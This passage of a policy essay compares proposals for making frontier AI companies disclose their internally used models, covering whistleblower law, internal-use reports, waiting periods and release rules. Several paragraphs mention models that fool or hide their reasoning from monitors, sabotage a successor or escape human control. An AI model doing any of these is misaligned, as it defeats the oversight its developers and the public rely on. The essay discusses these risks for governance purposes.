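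There is less evidence from Europe. The title of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* closely resembles the code's name for the document that signatories send to the AI Office. If Google wrote the report for the AI Office, the code has already helped bring about a public report of more than 90 pages.

### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees can reveal what company reports leave out, but the threat of financial loss can deter them. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the policy within days.

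SB 53 forbids retaliation against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. But Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, argues that late amendments greatly narrowed which employees the law protects. It covers those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and notices something alarming may not qualify, and neither would a contractor.

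The employees SB 53 protects can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The law doesn't cover reports to journalists, so it wouldn't have protected the employees who told Axios about unreleased models. The report must also be about a danger or a violation, so an employee who only thought the public should know how good a model was wouldn't be protected.

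European law protects whistleblowers more broadly. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. It protects contractors and job applicants as well as employees, and it allows them to go public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. In the US, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would likewise protect AI companies' contractors, but it is also about reporting dangers and violations to officials or managers.

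### Whom the proposals would inform

Some proposals for filling these gaps would inform the public, while others would mainly give officials more control.

| Proposal | What the public would learn | What others would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Charnock and colleagues' reports on internal use | Summaries of what internal models can do and how companies use them | Regulators and evaluators would get the sensitive details |
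| METR's requests for better evidence | More of the reasons behind companies' claims about risk | Evaluators would still see more than the public |
| Amodei's waiting period | Nothing directly | An agency would have to know when the company finished the model and how it used it |
| Patel's release rule | What the model is like, 90 days before it helps build the next one | Nothing extra |
| Brinton's release rule | What the model is like, by the time researchers use it | Nothing extra |
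| Piper's congressional subpoena | Whatever Congress publishes | Members of Congress would see the rest |

### Reports on internal use

Charnock and colleagues make the most detailed proposal. They list 15 questions that companies should answer about the models they use internally, and they consider the risks of the answers becoming known for each category of question.

| Category | Example | Risk of disclosing it | Suggested remedy |
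|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How do internal models differ from public ones in areas such as hacking? | Reveals strategy and may push rivals to speed up | Delay publication or give only broad figures |
| Usage | What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review? | Reveals working methods and attracts criticism | Publish a summary and give details to trusted outsiders |
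| Safety mitigations | Has the company tested whether a model can fool its monitors? | Helps attackers, or the model itself, evade the safeguards | Redact the public version |
| Governance | Who can use internal models, and which uses are forbidden? | Exposes weak practices, so companies may avoid examining themselves | Keep outside reviews confidential |

The paper favours a separate report over a section in a system card, because much internal use isn't tied to a particular release. If companies won't answer everything, it gives priority to four questions: how internal models differ in ability from public ones, which safeguards protect them, which worrying behaviours the company monitors, and how much of the training process humans review. Only the answer to the first would show how far ahead the unreleased models are. The paper asks for that answer in broad terms, so "somewhat better at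 hacking" might be enough, though Kaplan's three index scores already give more detail than that.

The reports would come out every 90 days, or sooner if a company's use of its models changed significantly. The second condition is very important because models are improving quickly. Anthropic's scores are rising by about 29 points a year, or about 7 points every 90 days, which is as large as the gap between its best internal and public models in November. An accurate report from January could therefore miss an entire gap of that size by April.

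Outsiders would also struggle to verify the answers. Charnock and colleagues think companies have little incentive to mislead, because a written record could embarrass them later. That is probably true of outright lies, but it is less reassuring about selective wording. Readers learned how uncertain Anthropic's estimate in the August report was only because METR had read the private version.

### METR's requests for better evidence

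METR's suggestions, such as publishing policies on internal use and reporting evidence that gives earlier warning, are mostly about the quality of what companies disclose.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing for herself, argues that it is too early to talk of outsiders "verifying" companies' safety claims, because companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to pass it. If experts can't yet agree on what the evidence means, relying on the private judgment of a few of them is risky, and publishing the evidence would let others find their mistakes.

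Anthropic's objection that such evidence could help competitors is weak for the results of a failed safety test, because a rival would learn little from them about how to build a better model.

### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, instead proposes slowing the loop in which AI helps build better AI. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models' abilities. An agency could later make this period much longer. The proposal is one of five principles for a federal law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

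According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Anthropic has begun an experiment with a 14-day version. It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment.

The usual complaint is that these delays are too short. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives estimates from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress:

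| Measure | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days, required by law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days, if Anthropic keeps to it throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

By contrast, the six-week delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks that figure is slightly too low. All of these figures are medians from very uncertain forecasts, and the estimate in the first row is generous because it applies the wait to every small improvement. A company could avoid the wait by improving its models in steps too small to count as significant. An agency would also have to decide when safety research becomes capabilities research, and many experiments are useful for both.

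A waiting period doesn't require a company to tell the public anything, but it could encourage earlier releases, because a company that can't use a model for research could still earn money by releasing it. The public would learn more from another of Amodei's principles, which would require companies to assess risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and to disclose serious incidents publicly. SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential, so public disclosure would be a large change. Amodei also wants all frontier companies to give evaluators employee-like access, but those evaluators might face the same limits as METR on what they can publish.

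Amodei wants any federal law to leave states free to require more. Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. If Congress instead replaced state laws with a weaker federal law, the public could lose the reports that California already requires.

### Release before research

Patel likes the waiting period but would require the model to be publicly available during it, so that no model could help build its successor until it had been on sale for at least 90 days. A week earlier, Brinton had suggested a simpler rule that companies could use only publicly released models for their internal research. Brinton doesn't think this would slow AI down enough by itself, but thinks the rule is clear and wouldn't do much damage to revenue or to America's lead over China.

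Either rule would let people judge a model for themselves, which is better than relying on any summary. It would also reverse the incentive Patel worries about, because companies couldn't use a model for research until they had done the work of releasing it.

The difficult case is a model that is too dangerous to sell but useful for research. Suppose a company finishes one on 1 January, but it is so good at biology that the company can't safely sell it until better filters are ready on 1 July. Building the next model takes eight months with older AI or five with the new model, and work proceeds at a steady pace.

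| Rule | Research can use the model from | Successor is ready | Time the public has the model before then |
|---|---|---|---|
| No waiting or release rule | 1 January | 1 June | None, the successor comes first |
| Amodei's, at 90 days | 1 April | About 5 July | A few days |
| Brinton's | 1 July | About 8 August | More than 5 weeks |
| Patel's | 29 September | 1 September, without the model's help | 2 months |

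Under Amodei's rule, for example, the company completes three-eighths of the work with older AI by April. The other five-eighths then take 5/8 × 5 months, or just over three months. A three-month wait therefore delays the successor by only about five weeks.

Under any of these rules, the public would learn nothing about the model before July. If the filters never became good enough, Brinton's and Patel's rules would keep the model out of research permanently, and the public might never hear of it. Amodei's rule would still let the company use it from April.

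Patel thinks keeping such a model out of research is the right result. He argues that a company that can't trust its monitoring to stop a customer from making a weapon can't trust it to stop a model from sabotaging its successor either. He says the problems a company must solve before selling a model are a subset of those it must solve before letting the model build another.

This argument is convincing only for some kinds of danger. A model that hides its reasoning from its monitors, as some of Axios's sources described, is probably more dangerous in the company's data centre than in a customer's browser. But a model can be honest and obedient and still be unsafe to sell, because it obeys the wrong people. Filters on a public model have to withstand millions of strangers, some of whom will try thousands of prompts, whereas a company can choose which employees use a model and watch them closely.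 In the example, the model might be fairly safe for a few hundred researchers who can't access its knowledge of biology.

Release rules could also lead companies to take greater risks with public safety. If a company must sell a model before using it for research, every week of extra safety testing delays its most important project. An independent body would therefore need to decide when a model was safe enough to sell. A government order to stop selling a model might also stop the research, which would make any dispute over a release far more serious.

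Patel would let companies sell a version with more safeguards, as Anthropic did when it sold Fable and restricted Mythos. The company in the example could then block all questions about biology, release the model in January and start research in April. That would solve much of its problem, but the public would be testing a version without the ability that made the model dangerous. Patel would also let public versions refuse frontier AI research, in which case customers couldn't test the ability that matters most to his argument.

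Anthropic may already be close to the situation in the example. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Anthropic voluntarily waits only 14 days before using a new model for capabilities research, so such a model could be helping to build its successor long before the public gets it. Under Patel's or Brinton's rule, Anthropic would also have had to pause that use while releases were paused.

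A duty to publish test scores would work better in this case if the main aim is to inform people. The company could report in January that it had a model with a certain index score and dangerous skill in biology, without giving anyone access to it. Customers couldn't check the figures, so an outside evaluator would have to. The duty wouldn't slow the research down, but even without a waiting period, voters and legislators would know about the model five months before its successor arrived.

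### A congressional subpoena

Kelsey Piper has proposed a congressional subpoena, which needs no new law because committees of Congress can already order people to testify or hand over documents. A company can't refuse simply because the documents contain trade secrets, though committees often agree to keep sensitive material confidential. Congress could, for instance, ask for the full version of METR's assessment, read it in private and publish the parts that wouldn't help a competitor.

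Political conditions may be improving. Lotz notes that the balance of power in Washington will soon shift and that calls for restrictions on AI are growing. But a committee might leak the documents or use them mainly to embarrass a company, and it would get information from a single point in time rather than regular reports. Enforcement can also be slow. If a company refuses, Congress can hold it in contempt, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and a civil case can take months or years. At Anthropic's current pace of progress, six months of legal argument would leave Congress with scores about 14 points behind the current ones.
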